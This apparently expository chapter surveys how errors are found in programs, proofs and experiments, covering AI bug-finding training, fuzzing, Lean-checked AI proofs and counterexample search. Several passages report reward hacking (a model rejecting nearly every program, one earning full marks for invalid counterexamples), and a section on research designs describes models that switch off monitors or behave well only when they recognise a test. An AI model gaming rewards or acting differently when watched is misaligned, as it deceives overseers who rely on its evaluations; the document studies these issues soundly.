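A computer can check whether an input breaks a program, so developers can reward a model in training for finding one that does. In *HarnessLLM*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code that generates inputs and checks the outputs. If the task is to sort a list, for example, the code can generate long random lists and check that each result is in order and contains the same numbers as the original. The model doesn't have to work out the correct output itself.

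During training, each buggy program came with a correct one. The model wrote a test and earned a reward of 1 if the correct program passed and the buggy one failed. It earned 0.1 if it found a legal input on which the two programs differed but checked the output incorrectly, and nothing otherwise. If the correct program hadn't been required to pass, the model could have earned rewards with a test that every program fails.

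A 4-billion-parameter model was first trained to imitate successful tests written by a model eight times its size. It then exposed the bug in 46% of attempts on Codeforces programs, and in 74% after reinforcement learning with this reward. The larger model exposed it in 55% of attempts when it wrote the same kind of test, and in 67% when it wrote inputs and expected outputs directly.

A fixed set of bugs stops being useful for training a tester model once the tester can find them all. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to supply harder ones. Whenever the tester broke a program, the second model wrote more solutions to the same problem until one passed the tester's latest test but was still wrong. The second model was trying to solve the problem correctly, because deliberate bugs might differ from natural ones. The tester earned separate rewards for predicting the correct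 output and for breaking the program, plus a small reward for following the required format. The trained tester exposed bugs with 37% of its tests, compared with 16% for an earlier model that had learned only from examples.

These systems assume that the program has a bug. Deng and colleagues trained a model called ARBITER to also decide whether it has one. At first, they rewarded the model only for its verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, it could do well by rejecting nearly everything. Its code runs fell from about five per program to less than one, and its accuracy on a balanced selection of new programs stayed below 60%.

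They then changed the reward for wrong programs to the following:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Says that the program is wrong | 0.05 |
| Writes an input generator that runs | 0.05 |
| Produces a legal input | 0.10 |
| Produces an input that breaks the program | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

ARBITER received a reward of 1 for correctly accepting a program. Its success rate at breaking wrong programs rose from 41% to 63% during training. It could still guess that a program was correct without testing it, much like the models that learned to bluff in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, but here the guess earned nothing if the official tests rejected the program.

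ARBITER also explained each suspected bug, and the explanation affected its reward only if it was too long. Three competitive programmers examined 400 of its reports. ARBITER had found a breaking input for 72% of the programs whose bugs it explained correctly, and for 10% of those whose bugs it explained wrongly or vaguely. Rewarding the input therefore seems to have been a decent substitute for rewarding the explanation. The explanation usually helped other models fix the program more than the input did, and giving them both was no better overall than giving them the explanation alone.

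### Counterexamples for failed proofs

A concrete example can be more useful when the repairer has only a terse error message. The tool Verus checks proofs that a Rust program meets its specification. If the program contains a loop, the proof usually needs invariants, which are statements that are true every time the loop starts another round. When a proof fails, Verus reports which statement it couldn't prove, but often not why.

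Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, give the example of a program that reads a list of share prices and finds the largest profit from buying on one day and selling on a later one. The proof includes the invariant that no pair of days anywhere in the list gives a larger profit than the best found so far. Verus rejects it. With prices of 5, 3 and 7, the best profit before the loop starts is 0, but buying at 5 and selling at 7 gives 2. This counterexample makes it clear that the invariant should cover only the days the program has already read.

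Sun and colleagues trained a model to write an example like this and then repair the proof. The model received its main reward if Verus accepted the repaired proof, and nothing if it had changed the program or its specification. It wasn't rewarded for whether the example was correct. It could also receive a smaller reward for stating the right invariants in a sensible order, since some make sense only once others hold. For instance, a claim about every price up to day i is safe only after the proof has established that day i exists. If the model included four of five expected invariants and put three of four dependent pairs in the right order, this part of the score would be 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

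| Version of the model | Proofs repaired |
|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary written reasoning | 39.3% |
| Trained to write a counterexample first | 50.5% |
| Then rewarded when Verus accepts the proof | 53.7% |
| Also rewarded for the order of invariants | 61.6% |

Writing a counterexample first made more difference than either reward. Across 471 problems, the final model did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which repaired about 56%. But it did much worse on proofs about real systems software, repairing 30% while Claude repaired 75%.

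The counterexamples also helped other models repair proofs. Sun and colleagues gave three models 118 failed proofs and compared the trained model's counterexamples with ordinary written diagnoses. Using counterexamples instead of diagnoses raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 11.9% to 19.5% and Claude's from 31.4% to 39.0%. The headline figure of 64% is DeepSeek-V4's relative increase, and its absolute gain was 7.6 percentage points.

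These counterexamples aren't guaranteed to be valid, and the model sometimes describes a sequence of steps that the program couldn't take. A false counterexample can waste an attempt, but it can't make Verus accept a bad proof. False counterexamples would be a serious problem if a person had to decide whether to believe them.

### Fuzzing and its rising cost

If a search finds no breaking input, the program may be correct or the search may have been too weak. Programmers face this problem with fuzzing, which *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs that may be malformed. A fuzzer usually checks for crashes and similar faults, so it doesn't need a correct program to compare with. It also doesn't need to analyze how the program works, because it can try an enormous number of inputs instead. According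 to *UltraFuzz* (2020), Google's OSS-Fuzz service used more than 25,000 machines to try ten trillion inputs a day, and found about 27,000 bugs in two years.

New bugs become harder to find as the search goes on. Suppose a random input triggers one bug once in a thousand tries, and each further bug is ten times rarer than the last. A machine that tries a million inputs a day will probably find four of these bugs on the first day. Ten machines will probably find five, and a hundred will probably find six. Finding one more bug in a day takes ten times as many machines, although ten machines would find the original four in about a tenth of the time.

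Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk reported this pattern in experiments with real fuzzers in 2020. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took twice as many machines, but finding linearly more bugs in the same time took exponentially more. The amount of a program's code that a fuzzer reaches also grows more slowly over time. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which each doubling of the running time added about the same amount of newly reached code.

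Persistence therefore takes many more sessions for each vulnerability found. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several rules for deciding how many more fuzzing sessions to run. The most efficient rule used about 92 sessions for each vulnerability it found. A rule that often ran more sessions was the most likely to run enough to expose a vulnerability, but it used about 680 for each one it found.

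The exponential growth in effort applies to a search that keeps using the same method. A fuzzer that tries random sums of money with ordinary coins will never break the coin program, however many machines it runs on, but someone who suspects that unusual coins matter may break it on the first try. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) used a mathematical model to compare four ways of searching. The simplest fuzzer found almost nothing new after a few months, while the more creative methods were still finding vulnerabilities ten years later. A long stretch without new bugs may therefore mean only that the method has found all the bugs it can.

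AI models also break more programs when given more attempts, but more attempts cost more. With one attempt per program, Gemini broke 44% of the UOJ programs that had passed the standard tests. With up to 100 attempts per program, it broke 93 of a sample of 100. Xu and colleagues estimated that an extensive search of this kind by language models would cost about $1 per program, or $100,000 a year for all submissions to UOJ. Running the ordinary tests costs less than $500.

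### Estimating how many bugs are left

Someone deciding whether to stop testing wants to know how many bugs remain. Ecologists similarly estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many fish in a second catch have marks. *STADS* (2018) makes a related comparison between software testing and the search for undiscovered species.

Suppose Alice and Bob review a program separately. Alice finds 20 bugs, and Bob finds 15, including 10 of Alice's. Bob has found half of Alice's bugs. If he is equally good at finding the bugs she missed, his 15 are half of the total, so the program has about 30. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different bugs, which leaves about five still to find. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15 ÷ 10.

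This assumes that Bob is as likely to find a bug Alice found as one she missed. In practice, some bugs are harder than others for everyone to find. Suppose the program had 20 more bugs that neither reviewer could find. Their reports would be the same, so the estimate would still be 30, but the program would have 50 bugs and 25 would still be undiscovered.

The estimate can also be too low when the hard bugs are unlikely, rather than impossible, to find. Suppose a program has 20 easy bugs and 40 hard ones, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding any given easy bug and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. Two reviewers would each find 22 bugs on average, with about 17 in common, which gives an estimate of about 29 bugs when there are actually 60.

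Xu's repair experiment provides a real example, because all 216 programs were known to be wrong. One can treat Gemini's attempts to break the programs and its attempts to repair them as two reviews. Gemini broke 99, repaired 104 and did both for 62, which gives an estimate of 99 × 104 ÷ 62, or about 166 faulty programs. It had broken or repaired 141 in total, so by this estimate about 25 remained, but the actual number was 75.

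Two copies of one model are probably poor reviewers for this purpose, since they tend to miss the same bugs and their large overlap makes the search look nearly complete. Reviewers who look for different kinds of bug cause the opposite error. If Alice checks only the arithmetic and Bob checks only what happens when a file is missing, their findings will overlap little and the estimate will be too high. Still, using different methods helps find more bugs. In the REFUTE experiments, random search was no better overall for o3-mini than asking for a breaking input, but it broke another 6% of the programs that the model's other methods had missed.

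### Bugs in programs that had passed every test

AI systems can now find mistakes that people have overlooked for years. Xu and colleagues collected 5,060 UOJ programs that had passed every test on the website, including the breaking inputs that users had added over time. Given many attempts, GPT-OSS-120B found errors in more than 10% of them.

That is over 500 faulty programs, compared with a little over 2,000 successful attacks by UOJ's users in the website's history. The website confirmed the results by running each new input on its official solution and on the other accepted programs. If an input had also broken the official solution, administrators would have looked for a fault in the problem or the input.

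The researchers deliberately took more programs from problems where users had often found mistakes, and the model's success varied widely between problems, so the 10% doesn't apply to accepted programs in general. On about 20 problems, the model broke more than 10% of the accepted programs. The programs were also contest entries, usually written by one person for a precisely stated problem, so the figure can't be applied to the software that banks or hospitals use.

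It does show that surviving past attacks can be weak evidence that a program is correct, even when anyone may attack it and the website keeps every successful attack as a test. GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the weaker models at breaking programs in a single attempt, but it was useful because it was cheap enough to run many times.

The model's failures are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues examined programs known to be wrong that had withstood repeated attempts to break them. These programs typically failed only on a very specific input, or used randomness in a way that made a breaking input hard to construct even for experts. This fits the theoretical result that finding a breaking input can be intractable in the worst case. If one of the 5,060 accepted programs has such a flaw, no number of failed attacks will distinguish it from a correct program.

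## Finding errors in mathematical proofs

A proof that a program works on every input would show what failed attacks can't, as long as the proof is correct. But mathematicians leave out whatever they expect a competent reader to supply. They call a step clear, say that another case is similar, or use someone else's theorem without showing that its conditions hold. A reader looking for an error has to fill these gaps, and sometimes a gap that looked easy to fill turns out to be an open problem.

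Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in June 1993. Nick Katz, one of the referees, spent the summer checking part of the manuscript line by line, emailing Wiles whenever he couldn't follow a step. Wiles answered each question satisfactorily until August, when one of his answers didn't hold up. He needed another year, and the help of his former student Richard Taylor, to find a way round the problem. To find the gap, Katz had to be one of the few people who could follow the argument, and he had to insist on understanding every step, but he didn't need an idea as original as Wiles's.

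### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries that share a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

Kempe began with the fact that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. He removed such a country, X, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, then put X back. If this always works, one can colour any map by adding one country at a time. The only difficulty comes when X's neighbours already use all four colours.

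Suppose X has four neighbours, which are red, blue, green and yellow in that order. Kempe looked at the red neighbour's red–green chain, meaning every country one can reach from it by crossing only red and green ones. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout the chain turns the red neighbour green and leaves red for X. If it does, the chain and X form a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The blue neighbour's blue–yellow chain can't cross the ring, so swapping blue and yellow throughout that chain turns the blue neighbour yellow and leaves blue for X.

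That part is correct. With five neighbours, the hard case has one colour on two neighbours that aren't next to each other. Say the neighbours are A (red), B (blue), C (yellow), D (green) and E (blue), in that order. Kempe argued as follows:

1. If A's red–yellow chain doesn't reach C, or its red–green chain doesn't reach D, one swap makes red available for X.
2. Otherwise, the red–yellow chain and X form a ring that separates B from D. Swap blue and green in B's blue–green chain, so that B turns green.
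3. The red–green chain and X also form a ring, which separates E from C. Swap blue and yellow in E's blue–yellow chain, so that E turns yellow.
4. No neighbour is blue any more, so X can be blue.

Percy Heawood, a mathematician at Durham, showed in 1890 that the swaps in steps 2 and 3 can interfere with each other. Red countries belong to both of A's chains, so the two rings can cross at a red country. B's chain and E's chain can then meet, with a green country in one bordering a yellow country in the other. Step 2 turns the green country blue, step 3 turns the yellow one blue, and two blue countries now share a border. Doing the swaps one at a time doesn't help, because the first can break the ring that the second depends on. Heawood drew a map of 25 countries on which this happens.

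This is a global flaw, like the one with the library's fire alarm and electric doors. Each swap is valid alone, so a reader who checks them separately will approve both. The simplest picture of the argument also shows two rings that don't cross.

Testing the theorem on maps wouldn't have exposed the mistake either, because the theorem is true. Heawood's own map is easy to colour with four colours; only Kempe's procedure fails on it. To find the flaw, a reader had to suspect the double swap and then build a map on which it failed. Kempe did have careful readers. William Story, an editor of the journal that published the proof, added a note on some special cases that Kempe had skipped. Mathematicians have since found maps with only nine countries on which the procedure fails, so someone with the right suspicion in 1879 might have found one by hand.

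Heawood used much of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are always enough. With five colours, X is hard to colour only if it has five neighbours of five different colours, and then Kempe's argument for four neighbours works with a single swap. Kempe admitted the mistake but couldn't repair it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using Kempe's chains and a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases.

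Finding an error can also take new mathematics. In 1880 the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait published another proof of the four color theorem. He assumed that every convex solid with three edges at each corner has a closed route along its edges that visits every corner exactly once. Readers noticed within about a decade that he hadn't proved this, but nobody could show it was false until 1946, when William Tutte found a solid with 46 corners and no such route.

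### A proof that failed in a week

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a manuscript of about 100 pages in which he claimed to prove that P and NP differ. Dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists discussed it on blogs and a shared website, and within about a week most of them were convinced that the approach failed.

Readers found a problem with Deolalikar's argument without having to understand all of it first. The argument relied on the way solutions to hard, random satisfiability problems fall into many separate clusters. Readers pointed out that solutions cluster in much the same way in another kind of problem, where each condition requires an odd or an even number of variables to be true. Computers solve those problems quickly with linear algebra. The argument therefore seemed to prove that an easy problem was hard, unless some step applied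 only to the first kind of problem, and nobody could find such a step. Neil Immerman, an expert in the branch of logic that Deolalikar had used, then identified two specific mistakes.

Deolalikar had far more readers in a week than Kempe had in years, which must have helped them find the error. Deolalikar's readers could also test the argument on a problem whose answer they already knew. Kempe's readers had no map that needed five colours, so they couldn't use one to show that his method proved something false.

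Publicity doesn't always expose an error quickly. László Babai's fast algorithm for telling whether two networks are identical apart from their labels was major news in computer science in 2015, but 14 months passed before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in the analysis. Babai repaired it within days. As with Kempe, most of the argument was sound.

### What a proof assistant leaves to check

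A proof assistant such as Lean doesn't accept gaps, because it checks only formal proofs. Kempe's proof would have failed at step 4, where Lean would have required a proof that the map is still properly coloured after both swaps.

Filling every gap takes a lot of text. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, a result in algebra explained below, takes 70 pages in ordinary mathematical language and about 73,000 lines in Lean, or roughly a thousand lines per page. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's models produced in November 2026 runs to 17.4 million lines. A person reading one line a second without stopping would need about 200 days to finish it.

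People don't have to read those lines to know that the steps are valid, but they do have to check that the theorem in the file is the one they care about. A mistake that makes the theorem false will come to light, since nobody can prove it, but a mistake that makes the theorem too weak can survive. Fermat's last theorem, for example, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. If someone forgets the word "positive", the statement is false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. If someone instead adds a needless condition, such as a, b and c all being prime, the theorem becomes easy enough for a student to prove, and Lean will accept the proof.

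Definitions can cause the same trouble. In Lean's standard library, 1 ÷ 0 equals 0, and so does 3 − 5 in the natural numbers. These conventions are convenient and consistent, but a formula that relies on them may not mean what a reader expects.

When a trusted version of the statement already exists, a program can compare the new statement with it. Anthropic's models wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem in just under two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the mathematics library that Lean's users maintain. Rute (2025) suggested preparing formal statements of many open problems before anyone claimed a proof, so that everyone would work from the same version, but warned that these statements could themselves be wrong.

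For newer results, people have more to compare. One example is VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

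Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that both give a minimum number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size but more slowly than an exponential. Anthropic's minimum is higher. The proofs share some ideas but differ at key points, and three days after their release no mathematician had gone through Anthropic's in full, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

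Since Lean had checked the steps, the most important things for a person to read were the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same operation, so the permanent equals the determinant and has the same shortcut. The theorem about permanents therefore has to exclude those systems. A reader would also want to check that the formal definition of a calculation isn't too restrictive. If it ruled out the shortcut for the determinant as well, the permanent would look hard only because of the definition. One way to test this is to prove, from the same definitions, that the determinant is easy to compute.

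A Lean file also doesn't make a paper understandable. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and many of its citations irrelevant. When she asked a model what one central component was for, it had to piece the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. The proof relied on a strange new code unlike the ones experts had been using. Moshkovitz could be confident in the result long before she knew why it was true.

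Sometimes the printed theorem and the checked one differ. On 26 October 2026 both companies announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned satisfiability problems in which each condition involves three variables. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that no method can do dramatically better. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares what each company printed with what Lean had checked:

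| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Running time in the paper | 2 to a power of order n log log n ÷ √log n | The same |
| Running time in Lean | 2 to a power of order n (log log n)² ÷ √log n | The same as in the paper |
| Who compared the two | Nobody named | AI models |

OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly slower method than the paper describes. Either method refutes the hypothesis, because both powers eventually fall below any fixed fraction of n. Both companies' Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers described an ordinary computer. Within two weeks, an independent programmer, Carlos Toledo, reported machine checks connecting the two, though some of the steps were still in prose. Someone found these differences by reading the files beside the papers, not through Lean, and they turned out to be harmless.

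### Checking proofs in ordinary language

The proof assistant Lean can check a proof only after someone has translated it into Lean's formal language. The checker in DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, grades proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose and reports the flaws it finds. Adding a second model, which judges whether those flaws are real, raised the average quality score of the checker's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1 without making its grades less accurate.

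DeepSeek then used the two models to label new proofs without asking experts. The checker examined each proof many times. A proof got a low mark if several checks reported serious flaws that the second model confirmed, and full marks if no check produced a confirmed flaw. With a checker like this, DeepSeek's proof-writing model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a famously hard contest for undergraduates. On the hardest problems, it kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks.

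Sixty-four independent checks would almost certainly catch a flaw that the checker had a 10% chance of noticing each time, but they would miss one that the checker always overlooks.

Research mathematics is a harder test, because there may be only a few people who can grade the answers. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that researchers have solved but not yet published. Anyone could try the first ten in February 2026. OpenAI posted its model's attempts on 14 February and believed its answer to the second problem was probably correct. Six days later, after seeing the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis, OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the answer now looked wrong. It still gave at least five of the other answers a high chance of being correct.

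The company's own review missed the flaw, but it came out within a week. Outside readers had the organisers' commentary to help them. Similarly, Recchia and colleagues found that AI critics named more errors when they could see a correct solution. An evaluator judging the first solution to an open problem doesn't have that help.

For the second round, the organisers ran four publicly available AI systems themselves and had 30 mathematicians grade the answers. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system solved six of the ten problems. That system, from ETH Zurich, used chatbots from three companies to vet and improve ChatGPT's answers. Another system that added checking to ChatGPT came second, and ChatGPT alone came third. The checking probably helped, although the systems differed in other ways too.

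No system solved three of the problems. In an early analysis, the ETH team said that some attempts lacked one unexpected idea needed to close the last gap, while others had the right plan but got details wrong. An attempt missing its final idea can look nearly finished, so the grader has to recognise that the remaining gap is the hard part of the problem.

The question itself can also be faulty. Suppose someone asks for the area of a right-angled triangle whose longest side is 10 and whose height from that side is 6. The usual formula gives ½ × 10 × 6 = 30. But no such triangle exists, because the right-angled corner has to lie on a circle with the longest side as its diameter, so the height can't be more than 5.

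SOOHAK, a test by 64 mathematicians, includes 99 problems with flaws like this, either contradictions or missing assumptions. A model earns credit only by naming the flaw. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports that the best model, GLM-5, identified nearly half of them. It beat GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were both much stronger on SOOHAK's research-level problems. Larger models and longer reasoning improved scores on the ordinary problems but didn't reliably help with the flawed ones.

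That may be partly because training rarely rewards a model for rejecting a question. Newer models may well do better. But the result suggests that getting better at solving problems doesn't necessarily make a model better at noticing flawed ones, even though rejecting the triangle problem takes no more geometry than "solving" it.

### Refuting conjectures

A conjecture is a proposal without a proof, and refuting one means looking for a counterexample that may not exist.

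Suppose, for example, that a depot delivers to several shops and each shop's order has to travel in one piece, even though splitting orders between routes can be cheaper. Yefim Dinitz, Naveen Garg and Michel Goemans proved in 1999 that one can always replace a split plan with an unsplit one without adding more to any road than the size of the largest order. Goemans conjectured that one can do this without raising the total cost. As late as October 2025, *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted Error-Bounded Variants*, by Swamy, Traub and colleagues, described extensive work on the conjecture and only limited progress.

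In July 2026 Dmitry Rybin announced a counterexample that GPT-5.6 had found after four short prompts. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026) go through it in detail in *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture*. Three shops order 15, 10 and 15 units. Each has a private road, which costs 2, 3 and 2 per unit respectively, and a free route along a chain of shared roads. Sending any shop's whole order by private road therefore costs 30. The split plan sends 10, 6 and 10 units by private road and the rest by the free routes, for a total of 20 + 18 + 20 = 58.

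In an unsplit plan, each road may carry up to 15 units more than it did in the split plan. That rules out sending any two orders by their free routes:

| Orders sent free | Shared road | Load | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops 1 and 2 | First | 40 | 39 |
| Shops 1 and 3 | Second | 30 | 29 |
| Shops 2 and 3 | Third | 25 | 24 |

(The first load includes shop 3's order, which uses that road on every route.) At least two orders must therefore go by private road, which costs at least 60. This is more than 58, so the conjecture is false.

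Anyone can check this with pencil and paper, because there are only eight ways to choose the routes. The one likely mistake is to overlook an unlisted route made by joining the start of one path to the end of another. Several of the model's constructions in the earlier rounds of Rybin's conversation failed because of such routes. *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) addresses this problem by using the proof assistant Isabelle to classify every route. The entry has the same date as Rybin's announcement.

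Finding the counterexample was much harder. The model ruled out thousands of candidates and worked out that the orders can't all be the same size. The public record doesn't show how it arrived at the final network. Ge and colleagues calculated that with that network, only about one in 1.2 million possible settings gives a counterexample. A computer can try a few million settings quickly, so these odds would not be a major obstacle for someone who already had the network. The difficult part was choosing the network, and no one had a good theory of which networks to try.

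Ge and colleagues then developed such a theory. When they gave it to ChatGPT, the model found six more counterexamples on the same network in about 25 minutes. In a later search, it found counterexamples starting from 94 different shapes of branching network. Ge and colleagues suspect that a person with this theory could have refuted the conjecture fairly quickly. If so, a counterexample small enough to fit on an index card was hard to find mainly because nobody knew where to look.

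A counterexample may also leave some cases of a conjecture open. The Jacobian conjecture, stated in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026), concerned polynomial formulas that turn n complex numbers into n others. The conjecture was that such a formula can be reversed everywhere if it can be reversed near every point, a condition tested with a determinant. An AI-found counterexample refuted this in July 2026. Calculating the determinant and showing two inputs that give the same output is enough to confirm such a counterexample. But in September the mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) thought the two-variable case was still open.

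To train models for this kind of search, researchers need many false conjectures, which they can make by removing assumptions from true theorems. For example, if a divides b × c and has no common factor with b, then a divides c. Without the condition about common factors, this is false, because 4 divides 2 × 2 but doesn't divide 2. *Learning to Disprove*, from March 2026, applied this method to Mathlib to make about 575,000 altered theorems and used Lean to check the model's answers.

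*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate small program for each conjecture to check proposed counterexamples. In the example, the program would test whether a divides b × c and whether a fails to divide c. The researchers began with 6,748 undergraduate theorems, removed one assumption at a time to get 18,262 candidates, and kept 4,707 after filtering out those that were still true, made no sense or lacked a working checker. One of the researchers, who had graduate training in mathematics, reviewed 177 of the checkers' decisions and agreed with 173.

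They trained a small model in several ways, then tested whether it could refute false conjectures and recognise true theorems:

| Training | Refuted false conjectures | Recognised true theorems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% |
| Imitating worked counterexamples | 35% | 0% |
| Then rewards with partial credit | 50% | 34% |
| Then rewards without partial credit | 50% | 65% |

After training by imitation alone, the model never identified a true theorem as true when it was presented in the same format as the training examples. Every theorem in those examples was false, so the model had learned to produce something that looked like a counterexample for every question.

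Partial credit preserved some of this habit. It gave the model up to 0.35 points for an object that met the remaining assumptions without refuting anything, and took away 0.3 points for answering that no counterexample existed. Without partial credit, a failed attempt earned nothing and giving up carried no penalty. That reward had its own loophole. According to the published formula, the model earned full marks for any object that broke the conclusion, even if it also broke an assumption. In the example, 3, 5 and 7 would earn full marks because 3 doesn't divide 7, although 3 doesn't divide 5 × 7 either. The trained model's answers broke the conclusion 59% of the time but were valid counterexamples only 50% of the time.

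## Finding flaws in research designs and safety plans

Checking a counterexample to a theorem means confirming that it meets the assumptions and violates the conclusion. A suspected flaw in an experiment or safety plan can rarely be checked this way. Nobody can state every requirement the experiment or plan must satisfy or list every way it could fail, and there is often no quick way to test the suspected flaw.

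Suppose researchers hope a new training method will stop a model from sabotaging its work. They write 500 tasks in which the model could switch off a program that monitors it, then give all of them to both the original model and the retrained one. Both models get the same instructions, and the people scoring the results don't know which model produced them. The original model switches off the monitor in 100 tasks and the retrained model in 10, so the researchers conclude that the method cuts sabotage by 90%.

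But every task is in a file called scheming_test.py, and the models can see the name. (A scheming model pursues a hidden goal.) The retraining may only have taught the model to behave well when it recognises a test, and the experiment can't rule this out because the results would be the same. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives this file name as an example of a mistake that an AI doing research might make but a person probably wouldn't.

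A sorting program's specification determines, for every input, which outputs are wrong. The only requirement for this experiment is that it show how the model will behave in real use. The researchers can turn part of that requirement into explicit conditions, such as equal instructions and blind scoring, and their design meets all of these. But it violates another condition, which they could write down only if they knew every cue a model could use to detect a test.

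A reviewer also has no list of possible flaws to work through, and so has to think of each one before checking it. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has an enormous number of inputs, but a computer can start trying them one by one. In the experiment, by contrast, the giveaway might be the file name, a company that doesn't exist, suspiciously round figures in a spreadsheet or something no person would notice.

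Someone who suspects the file name can rename the file and run the tasks again. If the retrained model now sabotages 80 of them, the suspicion was right. If it still sabotages only 10, the method may work, or the model may be recognising the tests in some other way. Other doubts are harder to settle, because directly testing whether the model would switch off a monitor when that could do serious harm requires giving it the chance to do so.

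### Choosing the sounder of two experiments

Researchers can still measure how well models judge experiments if they plant the flaws themselves. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from 981 highly rated machine-learning papers. A language model described each experiment in about 1,000 words, then changed about 2% of the text to introduce a single flaw. In about a fifth of the altered designs, the flaw was a confound.

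The models had to choose the sounder design in each of 1,858 pairs. They saw every pair twice, in opposite orders, and got credit only if they chose the original both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer about 8% of the pairs and did slightly better than Opus 5 on the rest.

The order of the two designs strongly affected some models' choices. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in 66% of individual comparisons, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. On 871 pairs, it preferred the sound design in one order and the flawed design in the other. Another model read the explanations Opus 4.6 gave for its correct choices on these pairs and found that 92% named the planted flaw and correctly explained the harm it did. So Opus 4.6 could identify a flaw in one order and still prefer the design containing it in the other.

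The models misjudged flawed designs because they took extra detail as a sign of rigour and common practice as a sign of validity, and gave a design credit for disclosing a problem it hadn't solved. Some models repeated the flawed design's own justification. In one pair, the flawed design left failed runs out of its win rate. If a method fails in 50 of 100 runs and wins 40 of the others, leaving out the failures raises its win rate from 40% to 80%. One model called the exclusion a red flag when it saw the two designs in one order, but wrote that the exclusion dealt with the problem perfectly when the order was reversed.

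On 896 of the harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when they were told that one design contained a deliberate flaw. They improved most when they were also told what kind of flaw it was, such as an unfair comparison or a leak of test data. Part of the difficulty was therefore working out what to look for.

An evaluator usually has only one proposal and no sound version to compare it with. To imitate this, Ebadian and colleagues had the models score each design separately from 0 to 100, and counted a pair as correct if the original scored higher. Opus 5 got 68.8% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it could compare the two designs directly.

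These scores may understate performance on ordinary flaws, because the researchers had removed pairs that a group of models found easy. Some of the planted flaws were debatable. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, and the researchers estimated from their verdicts that 86% of the full set contained a real and important flaw. In most of the pairs they rejected, the reviewers agreed that the experiment had changed but not that it had become worse, so even experts who have found the difference between two designs may disagree about whether it is a flaw.

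### When the evidence is missing

A planted change is there in the text to be noticed, but a study can also fail because of what it leaves out. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases.

They looked at a common way of measuring a policy's effect. Suppose emissions fall by 8% in a province that introduces a carbon price and by 3% in a neighbouring province that doesn't. The method attributes the 5-percentage-point difference to the carbon price. This is right only if emissions in the two provinces would have changed by the same proportion without the carbon price, so careful researchers show that they moved together in earlier years. Researchers also check that companies didn't start cutting emissions before the price took effect, and that no other policy began at the same time.

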